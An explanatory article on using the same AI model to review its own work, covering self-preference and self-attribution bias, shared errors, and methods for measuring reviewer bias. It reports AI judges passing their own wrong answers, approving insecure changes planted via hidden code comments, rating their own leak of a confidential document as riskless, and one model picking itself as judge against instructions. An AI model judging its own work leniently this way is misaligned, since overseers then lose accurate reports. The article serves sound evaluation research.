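# Reviewing AI work with the same model that wrote it: fresh contexts, independent derivation, re-execution and the biases that remain

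## Two ways a model's review of its own work goes wrong

In same-model review, an AI model checks work that the same model produced, such as code, an answer to a question, a proof, a table or a report. The check ends in a verdict, a score or a list of faults. These are large language models, which learn from very large collections of text and then write text themselves, one small piece at a time. They now produce work faster than people can read it, so many developers use models to review it too. Researchers call a model in that role a judge, a critic or a verifier.

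The base model is the trained network, whose fixed numerical parameters hold what it learned in training. The context is the text the model has to work with in one session, meaning its instructions, any documents and the conversation so far. A new session starts with an empty context but the same parameters, so one base model can be both author and reviewer. The author is the run that produced the work, called the artifact, and the reviewer is the run that judges it.

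### Why the reviewer is often the author's own model

Using a different model as the reviewer isn't always practical, though it seems the natural choice and OpenAI already offers cross-model review inside AI coding assistants (Song, 2026, *When Does a Second Model Help?*). A company may have approved only one supplier, or a confidentiality agreement may forbid sending the documents to anyone else. A second supplier also means another bill and another system to maintain.

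Sometimes the only alternative is a weaker model, which may be no improvement. In Song's experiment, a cheap reviewer from another developer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than the model that wrote the work did as reviewer. In the extreme case, only one system can both solve and judge a task. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) singles out this case as especially troublesome for training specialized models.

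Song's experiment used 30 artifacts (code modules, technical tutorials and presentation scripts) that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, according to the run logs. Each contained five planted errors. The same model then reviewed them, both in the session that had produced them and in new sessions. The reviewer shares the author's training data and parameters in both cases, but shares its conversation only in the original session.

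Two new-session reviews by the model that wrote the work together caught 42.7% of the planted errors, while one such review plus one by an outside model caught 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not significantly beat two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one. Song concedes that the records of the same-model sessions contain no raw model output, which makes the evidence for that side of the comparison weaker.

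Model developers also have models review their own work. In self-refinement, a model criticizes its own draft and rewrites it. In constitutional AI, a model critiques its own answers against written principles. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) gives both as examples of methods that could inherit any bias a model has toward its own text.

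### Leniency and shared errors

A reviewer that is the same model as the author can fail through leniency, when it could recognize a mistake but judges it mildly, or through a shared error, when it cannot recognize the mistake because it would make the same one.

Suppose a shop gives members 20% off, and using a $10 voucher must not reduce that discount. On a $100 order, a member with the voucher should get $20 off plus another $10, and pay $70. The author writes code that subtracts the voucher first and then takes 20% off the remaining $90. The member pays $72, because the discount is $18 instead of $20.

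A lenient reviewer understands the rule and would reject this code because of the order of the two steps if it were presented as a stranger's work. When the code is presented as the reviewer's own, or reads like its own, the reviewer accepts it and only remarks that the order might deserve a comment.

A reviewer that shares the author's error also reads the rule to mean that the voucher leaves the discount at 20%, which is what the code takes off. It works through the $100 order by hand, gets $72, the same as the code, and accepts. The review isn't lenient, so an instruction to be stricter would probably produce complaints about variable names and leave the $2 error in place.

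Both faults look the same in a log of verdicts, because in each case a wrong artifact passed. One can tell them apart by presenting the same artifact to the reviewer differently. If the verdict is harsher when the work appears to come from someone else, the reviewer already had the knowledge to catch the error.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models failed to correct errors in their own output that they corrected when the errors came from outside. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5% across models and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. On a set of school mathematics problems, models also used 179.5% more phrases that signal a correction when the error came from outside. Correcting oneself in the middle of an answer is a different task from reviewing finished work, so these percentages do not carry over directly. They do show that a model can have the knowledge to catch a mistake and still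 let it through.

The evidence for shared errors comes from comparing the mistakes of different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models with the same developer or underlying architecture, and also between more accurate models. On one leaderboard, models agreed about 60% of the time when both were wrong. Song cites this figure to warn against relying on several models at once.

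Reviewers also share mistakes. Pombal and colleagues tested five judges from five model families on requirements that every model under test had failed, so the right verdict was always "fail". If the judges' errors were random, they would have agreed no more than chance predicts. On a standard scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.31 on a test of instruction-following (only 60 items) and 0.15 on 1,850 programming tests, which means they were passing some of the same failures. Two runs of a single model have more in common than five models from rival developers, so there is little reason to expect their mistakes to overlap less.

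Published bias figures often mix the two faults. GPT-5, for example, wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own code had failed, against 1.9% for code by unrelated models. Pombal and colleagues treat the gap as self-preference, the habit of rating one's own output higher than its quality warrants. The gap remained when they controlled for how hard the mistakes were to spot. But that control does not remove shared error. A model that misread a problem while writing the code is likely to misread it again while judging, and it will then approve its own wrong solution and reject someone else's. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) also suggests that shared error contributes to the gap. Much of the self-preference it measured was deserved because the judge's answer was better, and the harmful kind persisted mainly on problems that the judge itself solved badly.

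### Recognition as a cause of leniency

Panickssery and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a model favors its own work, even when nobody has told it whose work it is, because it recognizes its own text. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, all since superseded, on summaries of news articles.

The judge model saw two summaries of the same article, one of them its own. It had to say which was better in one version of the task, and which it had written in the other. The results are averaged over both orders of each pair, which was necessary because Llama 2 reversed its preference 89% of the time when the order changed. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

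The researchers then fine-tuned the models to change how well they recognized their own writing. Fine-tuning is a short round of extra training on a small set of examples, here the summaries of 500 articles with the right answer to "which one did you write?". Recognition rose above 90% in both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The models' preference for their own summaries rose with it, and the relation was close to linear across the fine-tuned models.

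A correlation of this kind has other possible explanations, and the paper deals with some of them:

- Fine-tuning might have made the models write better summaries, which would justify the preference. The judges in fact slightly disfavored the summaries that the fine-tuned models wrote.
- Any fine-tuning at all might have had the same effect. The researchers trained further models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. Those models fell on the same line, so where recognition shifted by accident, preference shifted with it.
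- The preference might have nothing to do with authorship. When the researchers labeled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary that carried their own name. This happened on one of the two sets of articles and not clearly on the other.

Panickssery and colleagues claim only initial evidence that recognition causes the preference, and they had no independent measure of which summary was better. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues reran the summary test with a control. Where GPT-4's summary was the worse of the two, they replaced it with an equally inferior summary by another model and asked GPT-4 to judge again. GPT-4 gave the other model's inferior summaries more credit than its own, by about 18 percentage points on one set of articles and 23 on the other. The apparent favoritism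 came from GPT-4's trouble telling good summaries from bad. The rerun did not repeat the fine-tuning, so it did not test the link between trained recognition and preference.

### Familiarity as a cause of leniency

The rival explanation does not require a model to recognize its own writing. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) suggest in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that judges overrate text that is familiar to them, whoever wrote it, and that a model's own text is the most familiar to it.

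Their measure of familiarity is perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given what comes before it. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model gives the words of a three-word text, each a single token, probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words at each step. If the text is reworded and the probabilities drop to 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, the product is 1/8,000 and the perplexity is 20. The two wordings may mean exactly the same thing, but the model would have been much more likely to write the first.

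Wataoka and colleagues used a public collection of 33,000 conversations in which people had compared two models' answers. They first measured each judge's bias by comparing its choices with the human votes. GPT-4 as judge agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred GPT-4's answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges tested.

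They then sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Most of the judges favored the answer with lower perplexity, and four of them did so more strongly than people did. For most of the models, this preference was equally strong whether or not one of the answers was the judge's own. Each model's own answers also had lower perplexity, on average, than those of other models. Together, these two tendencies would lead a judge to prefer its own answers even if it didn't know who wrote them.

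A weakness of the analysis meant to explain this bias is that it omits GPT-4, the most biased judge, because the supplier did not expose the probabilities needed to compute perplexity. The six other judges were small open models from 2023, such as Vicuna and Koala. In a follow-up, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also favored low-perplexity text, but they did not judge any of their own answers.

### How the two explanations have held up

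Later tests on newer models suggest, with reservations, that recognition explains a judge's leniency toward its own work better than familiarity does. Pombal and colleagues tested nine open models as judges and compared how often each passed its own failures with how often it passed those of unrelated models. On programming tests the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for outputs of its own that it failed to identify. Familiarity, measured by perplexity, explained the leniency less well. If it were the cause, the ratio should have been close to 1 among the outputs most familiar to the judge, but on programming tests it was still 1.48.

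Models are not reliably good at recognizing their own text. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models asked to name which of the ten had written a text did about as well as random guessing. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, traced the conflicting results to test design, for instance whether the judge sees one text or two. They also found that models tend to claim the better text as theirs, and so fall below chance when the other author is the stronger model. This makes the 1.88 figure harder to interpret, since a judge that mistakes its wrong code for good code will be inclined both to claim it and to pass it. St. Amand and colleagues did reproduce the fine-tuning result in three newer models, which preferred their own text more after being trained to recognize it.

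A model does not need to work out who produced something if the context identifies the author. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 and then score one another's choices. The models wrote no prose, so writing style could not reveal the author, though each model's choices did follow a characteristic pattern. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges. This counts against familiarity as the cause of self-preference, because a judge's own pattern of choices should have been the most familiar to it. Labelling identical choices "your own selection" instead of "another language model" raised their score by 0.43 points on a seven-point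 scale. A related effect, self-attribution bias, arises when the conversation presents the work as the model's earlier turn.

### What each fault calls for

A reviewer's leniency depends on its relation to the text, so changing that relation can reduce the leniency. With labels removed and a new session started, the reviewer is no longer told who wrote the work, but the wording is the same, so a reviewer that favors familiar phrasing will still favor it. Paraphrasing the work changes the wording too, but it risks changing the meaning, which for code or a proof may be worse than the bias.

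None of this helps when the writer and the reviewer make the same error. A reviewer that misreads the discount rule in the same way will still get $72, even if every sign of authorship is removed from the code. A test that the model writes itself won't catch the error either, because its expected value will also be $72. Working out the answer again helps only when the second attempt is correct or makes a different mistake.

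The correction has to come from evidence that does not depend on the model's reading, and the kind of evidence needed varies with the mistake. If both runs misread the code as charging $70, running it will show that it charges $72. If both wrongly take $72 to be the right price, running the code will only seem to confirm it, and the reviewer needs a receipt that the shop knows is correct or a person who knows the intended rule.

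## Measuring how biased the reviewer is

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so the rate at which a reviewer picks its own answers over another model's is a misleading measure of its bias toward its own work.

Measuring a model's bias toward its own answers requires comparing its rankings with those of other judges, because its answers may be better or worse than the rest. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had eight models answer 620 medical questions from practicing physicians and then rank all eight answers to each question. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges also ranked its answers first overall. Qwen 3.5 122B's answers were among the two weakest sets, and it ranked them above only 30.2% of the others, but that was still higher than the other judges ranked them.

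To separate a reviewer's bias from the quality of the work, a tester needs to compare the reviewer's verdict with a known right answer, the verdicts of other reviewers, or errors the tester has planted.

### Work with known right answers

Some tasks come with an oracle, a source that gives the right output, such as an answer key or a set of software tests. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* used three sets of such tasks, in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Eleven judge models compared their own answers with those of seven other models and judged each pair in both orders.

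The key step was to look at the pairs in which exactly one answer was right. A judge's preference for its own answer is legitimate if that answer is right and harmful if it is wrong. On the mathematics problems, 96.57% of Qwen2.5-72B's preferences for its own answers were legitimate. This share is high because the model seldom got these problems wrong. But when its own answer was the wrong one, which is the case a review is meant to catch, it preferred that answer 86% of the time.

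Many reviewers see only one artifact and either accept or reject it. A tester can measure the bias of such a reviewer by comparing its false acceptance rate, the share of wrong artifacts it accepts, on the model's own work and on other authors' work. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, all six reviewers accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers.

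A reviewer can bring its false acceptance rate to zero by rejecting everything, so the tester also needs to measure the share of correct artifacts it accepts. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct artifacts accepted and the share of incorrect ones rejected. It is 50% for a reviewer that accepts everything, rejects everything or guesses.

### Verifier gain

A team usually wants to know how much better its output becomes once the reviewer has filtered it. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, defined a measure for this:

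verifier gain = precision of the accepted answers − accuracy of the author

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose an author writes 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong, and three reviewers check them.

| Reviewer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 54 of 60 | 16 of 40 | 77.1% | 17.1 points |
| Lenient | 57 of 60 | 36 of 40 | 61.3% | 1.3 points |
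| Very strict | 6 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 40 points |

The lenient reviewer accepts more right answers than the careful one, but it adds almost nothing because it also accepts nearly all the wrong ones. Gain is positive only if the reviewer accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. A weakness of this measure is that the very strict reviewer has the largest gain even though it rejects 54 right answers. Lu and colleagues had in mind a system that keeps asking the author for new answers until the reviewer accepts one, so rejecting a right answer only leads to another attempt. Where each artifact takes hours to produce, the team should also look at the rejected right answers.

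Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a reviewer. If the author is right 95% of the time, a reviewer that accepts everything is also 95% accurate, but it catches none of the author's errors.

Lu and colleagues measured gain for 37 openly available models on nine benchmarks, ranging from Sudoku and school mathematics to science questions and general knowledge. They first checked that the formula predicts real improvement. For 144 pairings of author and reviewer, they gave the author up to ten attempts, stopping when the reviewer accepted an answer. The predicted and actual improvements matched more closely with ten attempts than with three.

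In a comparison of models reviewing themselves, models from the same family and models from other families, self-review gave the smallest gain and review across families the largest. Models that solved more problems did not gain more from reviewing their own answers, and they were more likely to approve their own wrong answers.

Part of this difference arises because gain can never exceed the author's error rate. A model that is right 90% of the time can add at most 10 points by reviewing its own work, but it can add many more by reviewing a weak author's. False acceptance rates don't have this limit and show the same pattern, although a strong model's remaining mistakes also tend to be on the hardest problems.

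Training a model to reason through problems step by step seems to shrink the gain from self-review further. Lu and colleagues compared two generations of Qwen models before and after such training. The models became better at solving problems but more likely to accept their own wrong answers, and they gained less from self-review. The researchers suggest that reasoning models already check themselves while they work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. An error that survives the first check is likely to be one the model doesn't notice, so a second check by the same model is likely to catch fewer errors.

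This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5's gain from self-review also fell after training, though it hardly ever uses those phrases. Training may also make a model more confident in its own way of reasoning. Consistent with this, Lu and colleagues found that reviewers accepted more wrong answers when the author's solutions were more similar to their own.

Gains were smaller in factual recall, where a reviewer needs the same knowledge as the author, than in mathematics and logic, where checking is often easier than solving. But under self-review, gains were small on every type of task.

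### A grid of authors and reviewers

Reports, summaries and captions rarely have a single right answer, but one can still measure bias by having several models write them and every model review all the results. Suppose models A, B and C each write a report and score all three reports out of 100.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report by A | 89 | 70 | 80 |
| Report by B | 70 | 60 | 70 |
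| Report by C | 60 | 50 | 60 |

Reviewer B is strict and gives every report 10 points less than C does. All three reviewers rank A's report first, so it is probably the best. Neither fact is a sign of bias, and two subtractions remove them:

1. Subtract each reviewer's average (73, 60 and 70) from the scores in its column. A's column becomes +16, −3 and −13, and the other two become +10, 0 and −10. This removes strictness.
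2. Subtract each report's new average (12, −1 and −11) from its row. This removes quality.

The cells on the diagonal, where a model reviews itself, are now +4 for A, +1 for B and +1 for C. A favors itself: it gave its own report 9 points more than C did, while matching C's scores on the other two. Only 4 of those points remain because A's inflated score also raised the averages that the method subtracts. The same effect makes B and C look slightly biased when they aren't. The distortion shrinks as the grid grows, and with 12 models the same 9 points would appear as about 7.6 for A and less than 0.1 for each of the others.

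In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) built a grid of this kind with 12 models that can read images. Each model wrote captions for 4,500 photographs, then scored all 54,000 captions twice, with and without human-written captions for reference, for a total of 1,296,000 scores. All 12 models favored their own captions in both settings. Some also favored captions by related models. LLaVA-1.5, for example, preferred those by other LLaVA models.

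Koyama and colleagues also divided each column and row by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread, so their result shows how much a reviewer stands out from the others, but not by how many points. InternVL2.5-8B had the highest value, 3.02, close to the maximum possible for a row of 12. Its rating of its own captions stood out strongly, but it could still be only slightly higher in points if the other reviewers gave similar scores.

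A grid is more informative when the right answers are known. *PROVE* (2026) had four models check their own and one another's answers to questions about medical images, and each model did worst at checking its own. The study measured the chance that a reviewer scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. GPT-5.4 reached 0.801 on its own answers, and the other three models scored between 0.642 and 0.648 on theirs. Overall, review by another model scored 0.821 and self-review 0.726, but this difference is harder to interpret because the 0.821 comes entirely from reviews by GPT-5.4, the best reviewer.

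### One answer, many judges

Ansari and colleagues based their main measure on the same idea, but with ranks instead of scores. They hold one answer fixed and change only the judge. The bias is the average rank from the outside judges minus the rank given by the model that wrote the answer. If seven outside judges rank an answer 4th, 5th, 4th, 6th, 5th, 4th and 7th, their average is 5. If the model that wrote it ranks it 3rd, the bias is +2 positions. Writing better answers doesn't in itself raise a model's measured bias, because every judge ranks the same text.

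The eight judges were two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family. They saw the answers without names and in random order. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the others did, out of a possible seven. All eight showed some bias, ranging from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5, which had the highest win rate, had only the fourth-largest bias, at 0.97.

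Ranks have an advantage over scores because they aren't affected by how strict a judge is in general. GPT-5.6 Terra was a strict scorer overall, and it scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the outside judges did. Yet it ranked those answers 2.22 positions higher than the outside judges did.

The bias barely changed when the researchers removed the scoring criteria (+1.26 on a sample of 100 questions). Hiding the writers' names from the judges didn't reduce it either, at least for this kind of text. On 200 questions, it was 1.24 positions with the names hidden and 1.15 with the names shown.

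The outside panel consists only of other models, and Ansari and colleagues had not finished having physicians check the answers. So when a judge disagrees with the panel about its own answer, the judge might be right. Like many published bias figures, the measure also does not separate leniency from shared error.

### How much of the preference is bias

The 86% figure for Qwen2.5-72B shows that the model usually prefers its own wrong answer to a right one, but not necessarily because the answer is its own. A judge that can't solve a problem may also be fooled by wrong answers from other sources.

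Roytburg and colleagues tested this with the same control as in their GPT-4 rerun, counting as self-preference only how much more a model favored its own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers. Across nine datasets and 16 models, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured. On the mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers an average 32.9% chance of winning its vote, but gave other models' wrong answers an even higher chance.

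The other 10.4% is an average that hides a difference between small and large models. On general-knowledge questions, the excess preference for the model's own answers was 2.8 percentage points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested on them, 19.3 points for the largest, and 23.3 points for Llama-3.3-70B. A team would choose the larger models as reviewers, so the small average is not very reassuring.

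Strong models are also the hardest to test because they make few mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B kept an excess of 20 points on the mathematics problems, but it had answered only 20 of them wrongly. The 86% is based on few mistakes too.

It is useful to know both how often a reviewer passes its own wrong answers and how much more often it passes them than other models' wrong answers. If it passes half of its own and a third of other models', half of the author's errors get through, whatever the cause. Hiding the author's identity could help the reviewer catch at most about another sixth of all the author's errors.

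*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared only answers of equal quality. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers of 20 models to 100 everyday requests. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answer against its equals, with each pair shown in both orders. The researchers recorded how often a judge chose its own answer both times, then subtracted a baseline, the rate at which the same judge chose a given answer both times when neither was its own.

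LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74.1% of the time, about 31 points above its baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3% of the time, about 23 points below its baseline of 42.2%. Of the 20 models, eight clearly favored themselves, nine clearly disfavored themselves and three did neither.

A negative result might mean that Claude is biased against its own work, or that the two scoring models rated its answers too highly and Claude correctly rated them lower. Yang and colleagues checked their measure of equal quality against groupings made by three human experts. The two agreed 79.8% of the time on deliberately difficult cases, so some "equal" pairs were not equal. The medical study, which used a panel of models to judge quality, found that Claude Sonnet 5 favored its own answers by 0.65 positions. The two results don't contradict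 each other, because the model version and task differ, but a team couldn't use either to predict how its reviewer will judge answers the reviewer wrote itself.

### Planted errors

When a team has neither an answer key nor several models, it can insert known errors into sound work and count how many the reviewer finds, though choosing errors worth finding is hard.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. His first set was so basic that the models found them immediately, so he made the test harder by deleting text as well as changing it. For example, he removed the sentence explaining how the main measure was calculated. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the errors and the worst found 30. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. A reviewer seems to notice wrong statements more easily than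 missing ones, so a test that only alters numbers will overstate the reviewer's ability.

Planted errors can also be unfair or trivial, so *Tampered ML* (2026) has a human expert check them. The expert sees the original and altered designs of an experiment side by side, without being told which is which, and picks the sounder one. The expert then learns what the flaw was and decides whether it is valid, ambiguous or invalid.

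Counting only the errors found rewards a reviewer that complains about everything. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 with reasoning off made 704 comments and found 66 errors, while Claude Opus 4.8 made 227 and found 52. Nobody checked how many of the other comments were correct. Including unaltered papers would help, but complaints about those papers can also be correct, so a person has to read at least a sample.

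In Song's experiment with 150 planted errors, 14 review sessions crashed or returned unreadable output, and the original scoring mistakenly counted them as reviews that found nothing. Song excluded these 14 sessions. He also ran his significance tests on the 30 artifacts rather than the 150 errors or the 900 sessions, because errors in the same artifact are not independent evidence, and neither are repeated reviews of it.

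The main weakness of planted errors as a test of same-model review is that the author did not make them. A reviewer may catch them easily and still miss the mistakes it would make itself, so the test probably overestimates how many real errors it will catch. To measure favoritism, the tester can plant the same errors in the model's own work and in comparable work by someone else, then compare the catch rates.

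### Evidence from public code

AI products now both write and review pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program on GitHub, a website where programmers share and develop software. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 248,641 pull requests that an AI product had written and at least one AI product had reviewed. The product that wrote the pull request also reviewed it in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269. A few thousand pull requests had both kinds of review and are counted in both figures.

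If products went easy on their own work, one might expect fewer comments on it. Three of the four reviewers with enough data left more:

| Reviewer | Average comments on its own pull requests | Average comments on other products' |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2.35 | 1.49 |
| Devin | 1.80 | 1.09 |
| Amazon Q | 8.08 | 4.94 |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.89 | 0.91 |

This is weak evidence against leniency. The higher averages come mostly from a small number of pull requests with very many comments, and the products may write different kinds of changes for different projects. A long review can also consist of style remarks and miss the bug. Most importantly, nobody knows which of these pull requests contained errors. One product may also run several models, and several products may share one, so the same product is not necessarily the same model. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb draw no causal conclusion.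 They propose planting known defects in realistic pull requests and comparing reviewers that run on the same model, a related one and an unrelated one.

### A test for a small team

A team can run a useful version of these tests in a few days if it has tasks with known answers. The team compares how often the reviewer passes wrong work from its own model with how often it passes wrong work from other sources.

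1. Have the author do tasks from the team's normal work, and use the oracle to sort the results into right and wrong. Continue until there are 120 wrong artifacts, and keep 120 right ones.
2. Collect 120 wrong artifacts by other authors, on the same tasks if possible. A team that may use only one model can take rejected work by its own staff or wrong answers from a public benchmark.
3. Give each artifact to the reviewer in a new session, without naming the author, and record whether it accepts or rejects. Count crashed sessions separately.
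4. Compare the false acceptance rates for the two sets of wrong artifacts, and use the right artifacts to work out balanced accuracy and verifier gain.

The number 120 comes from the standard formula for comparing two proportions. With that many wrong artifacts in each set, a test at the usual 5% significance level has a 90% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 30%. Detecting a difference between 40% and 30% would take about 470 wrong artifacts in each set. Ansari and colleagues calculated similar numbers for other designs. Detecting a fairly small difference between judges takes 119 paired scores, and telling a 65% win rate from 50% takes 114 comparisons.

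Suppose the reviewer passes 60 of its own model's 120 wrong artifacts, 36 of the other authors' 120, and 108 of the 120 right ones. The false acceptance rate is 50% for its own model's work and 30% for the others', a gap of 20 points with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 32 points. Balanced accuracy on the model's own work is 70%, the average of the 90% of right artifacts it passes and the 50% of wrong ones it rejects.

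Verifier gain has to be calculated from the author's accuracy on normal work, because the test set contains a much higher share of wrong artifacts. If the author is right 80% of the time, then out of 100 artifacts the reviewer accepts 72 of the 80 right ones and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. Precision is 72 out of 82, or 87.8%, a gain of 7.8 points over the author's 80%.

Most of the effort goes into finding wrong artifacts. An author that is right 80% of the time needs about 600 tasks to produce 120 wrong artifacts, and one that is right 95% of the time needs 2,400. Reviewing the same 30 mistakes four times each is not a substitute for reviewing 120 different mistakes. A team that can collect only 30 can still detect a very large gap, but a small observed gap would be weak evidence of a real one.

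The reviewer should run in the same software and with the same instructions during testing as in real use. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* shows how much the software can matter in a related task. Claude Opus 4.6 had to choose which model should act as a judge, and the prompt recommended a competitor. The model chose itself 92% of the time inside Anthropic's coding tool and 7% of the time when called directly.

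## Taking the review out of the author's conversation

The least compute-intensive way to reduce a reviewer's leniency is to hold the review in a fresh context, a new session without any of the author's conversation. It doesn't need a second model. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) estimates that a review session uses about 5,000 tokens, compared with more than 50,000 for a typical session that produces the work.

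Many people simply ask the model to check its work in the same conversation. This is convenient, and it can be cheaper because the provider can reuse the computation it has already done on the conversation. But the reviewer then judges the result with the author's plans, explanations and claims of success in its context.

### Milder ratings for work in the model's own turn

In a conversation with a model, the user and the model take turns, and whatever stands in the model's turns looks like its own earlier output. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether this placement changes a verdict when the work stays the same. Ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated code changes and actions on a computer in three arrangements:

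- Baseline: the work appears in the user's turn of a new conversation, with no author implied.
- Previous turn: the work appears in an earlier turn of the model's own, and the user then asks for a rating.
- Same turn: the model produces the work and rates it in a single reply.

Each of the ten models rated work more leniently on at least some tasks when the work appeared in its own turn. This is self-attribution bias. Unlike with self-preference, the work's style and quality cannot explain the difference, because the researchers compare two ratings of the same work.

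The clearest measurement comes from repairs to real software, where the project's tests show whether a repair works. Khullar and colleagues report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which, as in *PROVE*, is the chance that a reviewer rates a random right answer above a random wrong one. When models rated their own repairs, AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in the previous-turn arrangement and 0.89 in the same turn. In pairs of one right and one wrong repair, the reviewer therefore put the wrong one ahead about 1 time in 100 in a new conversation and about 11 times in 100 in the same turn. AUROC fell mostly because ratings rose much more for wrong repairs than for right ones.

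In one test, the researchers hid comments in the code that asked for insecure changes, and kept only the cases where the model had complied. In one setting, reviewers were five times as likely to approve such a change when it appeared as their own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own action. The opposite reversal was five to ten times less common.

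Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before it rated code for harm did not consistently reduce the bias. Merely stating authorship in the prompt had little effect on ratings. In a new conversation, average ratings were usually within half a point of one another on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt said "you wrote this", "another model wrote this" or nothing about authorship.

It isn't clear what causes the effect. In the online discussion of *Self-Attribution Bias*, one reader wondered whether part of the effect comes from the same text appearing in the context twice, which the experiments don't rule out. Another reader noticed that most judges rated GPT-5's code below that of the much smaller GPT-5 nano, which suggests the ratings may not measure quality well. The tasks were short, so they don't show how large the bias is after hours of work in one session.

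### Why tests on stored work miss the effect

Teams usually check a reviewer by having it rate a fixed set of artifacts of known quality, written by other models or by people. Khullar and colleagues found that such a test can miss the bias even if it places each artifact in the reviewer's own turn.

They had models rate one another's work as well as their own, and the milder ratings occurred mainly when a model rated its own. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code, AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both the previous-turn and same-turn arrangements. When GPT-5 rated its own code, AUROC was 0.92 in the previous-turn arrangement and 0.89 in the same-turn one. The researchers infer that a model somehow recognizes its own work, and that work from elsewhere does not fully pass as its own.

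Suppose a model rates stored wrong repairs around 4 and stored right ones around 9, so the team accepts anything rated 7 or higher. In use, the model rates its own mistakes 7 or 8, and most of them pass. To find this out in advance, the team has to have the model do each task and then review its own result in the setup the team will use.

The effect sometimes appeared on other authors' work. Models still underrated the risk of phishing and malware scenarios whose actions they had not chosen. On a set of essays, presenting the work as the model's own shifted scores by amounts that ranged from +0.74 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku to −2.42 points for Gemma 3.

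A new conversation removed most of the favoritism on the coding task. The researchers pointed out in the same online discussion that models showed little systematic leniency toward their own code when every cue to authorship was removed.

### How many more errors a fresh session finds

Milder ratings matter most if they cause a reviewer to miss errors, but the evidence that they do is weaker. Song's *Cross-Context Review* experiment used the 30 artifacts with 150 planted errors that he later reused to compare different models. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed each artifact three times in each of four ways and listed the errors it found.

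Here precision (P) is the share of listed faults that match a planted error, and recall (R) is the share of planted errors that the reviewer found. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

If a reviewer lists ten faults and two of them match two of the five planted errors, its precision is 20%, its recall is 40% and its F1 is 26.7%. These are Song's averages across artifacts:

| Review | What the reviewer sees | Precision | Recall | F1 |
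|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The artifact only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| One review in the author's session | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Subagent (a separate session that the main one starts) | The original request and the artifact | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
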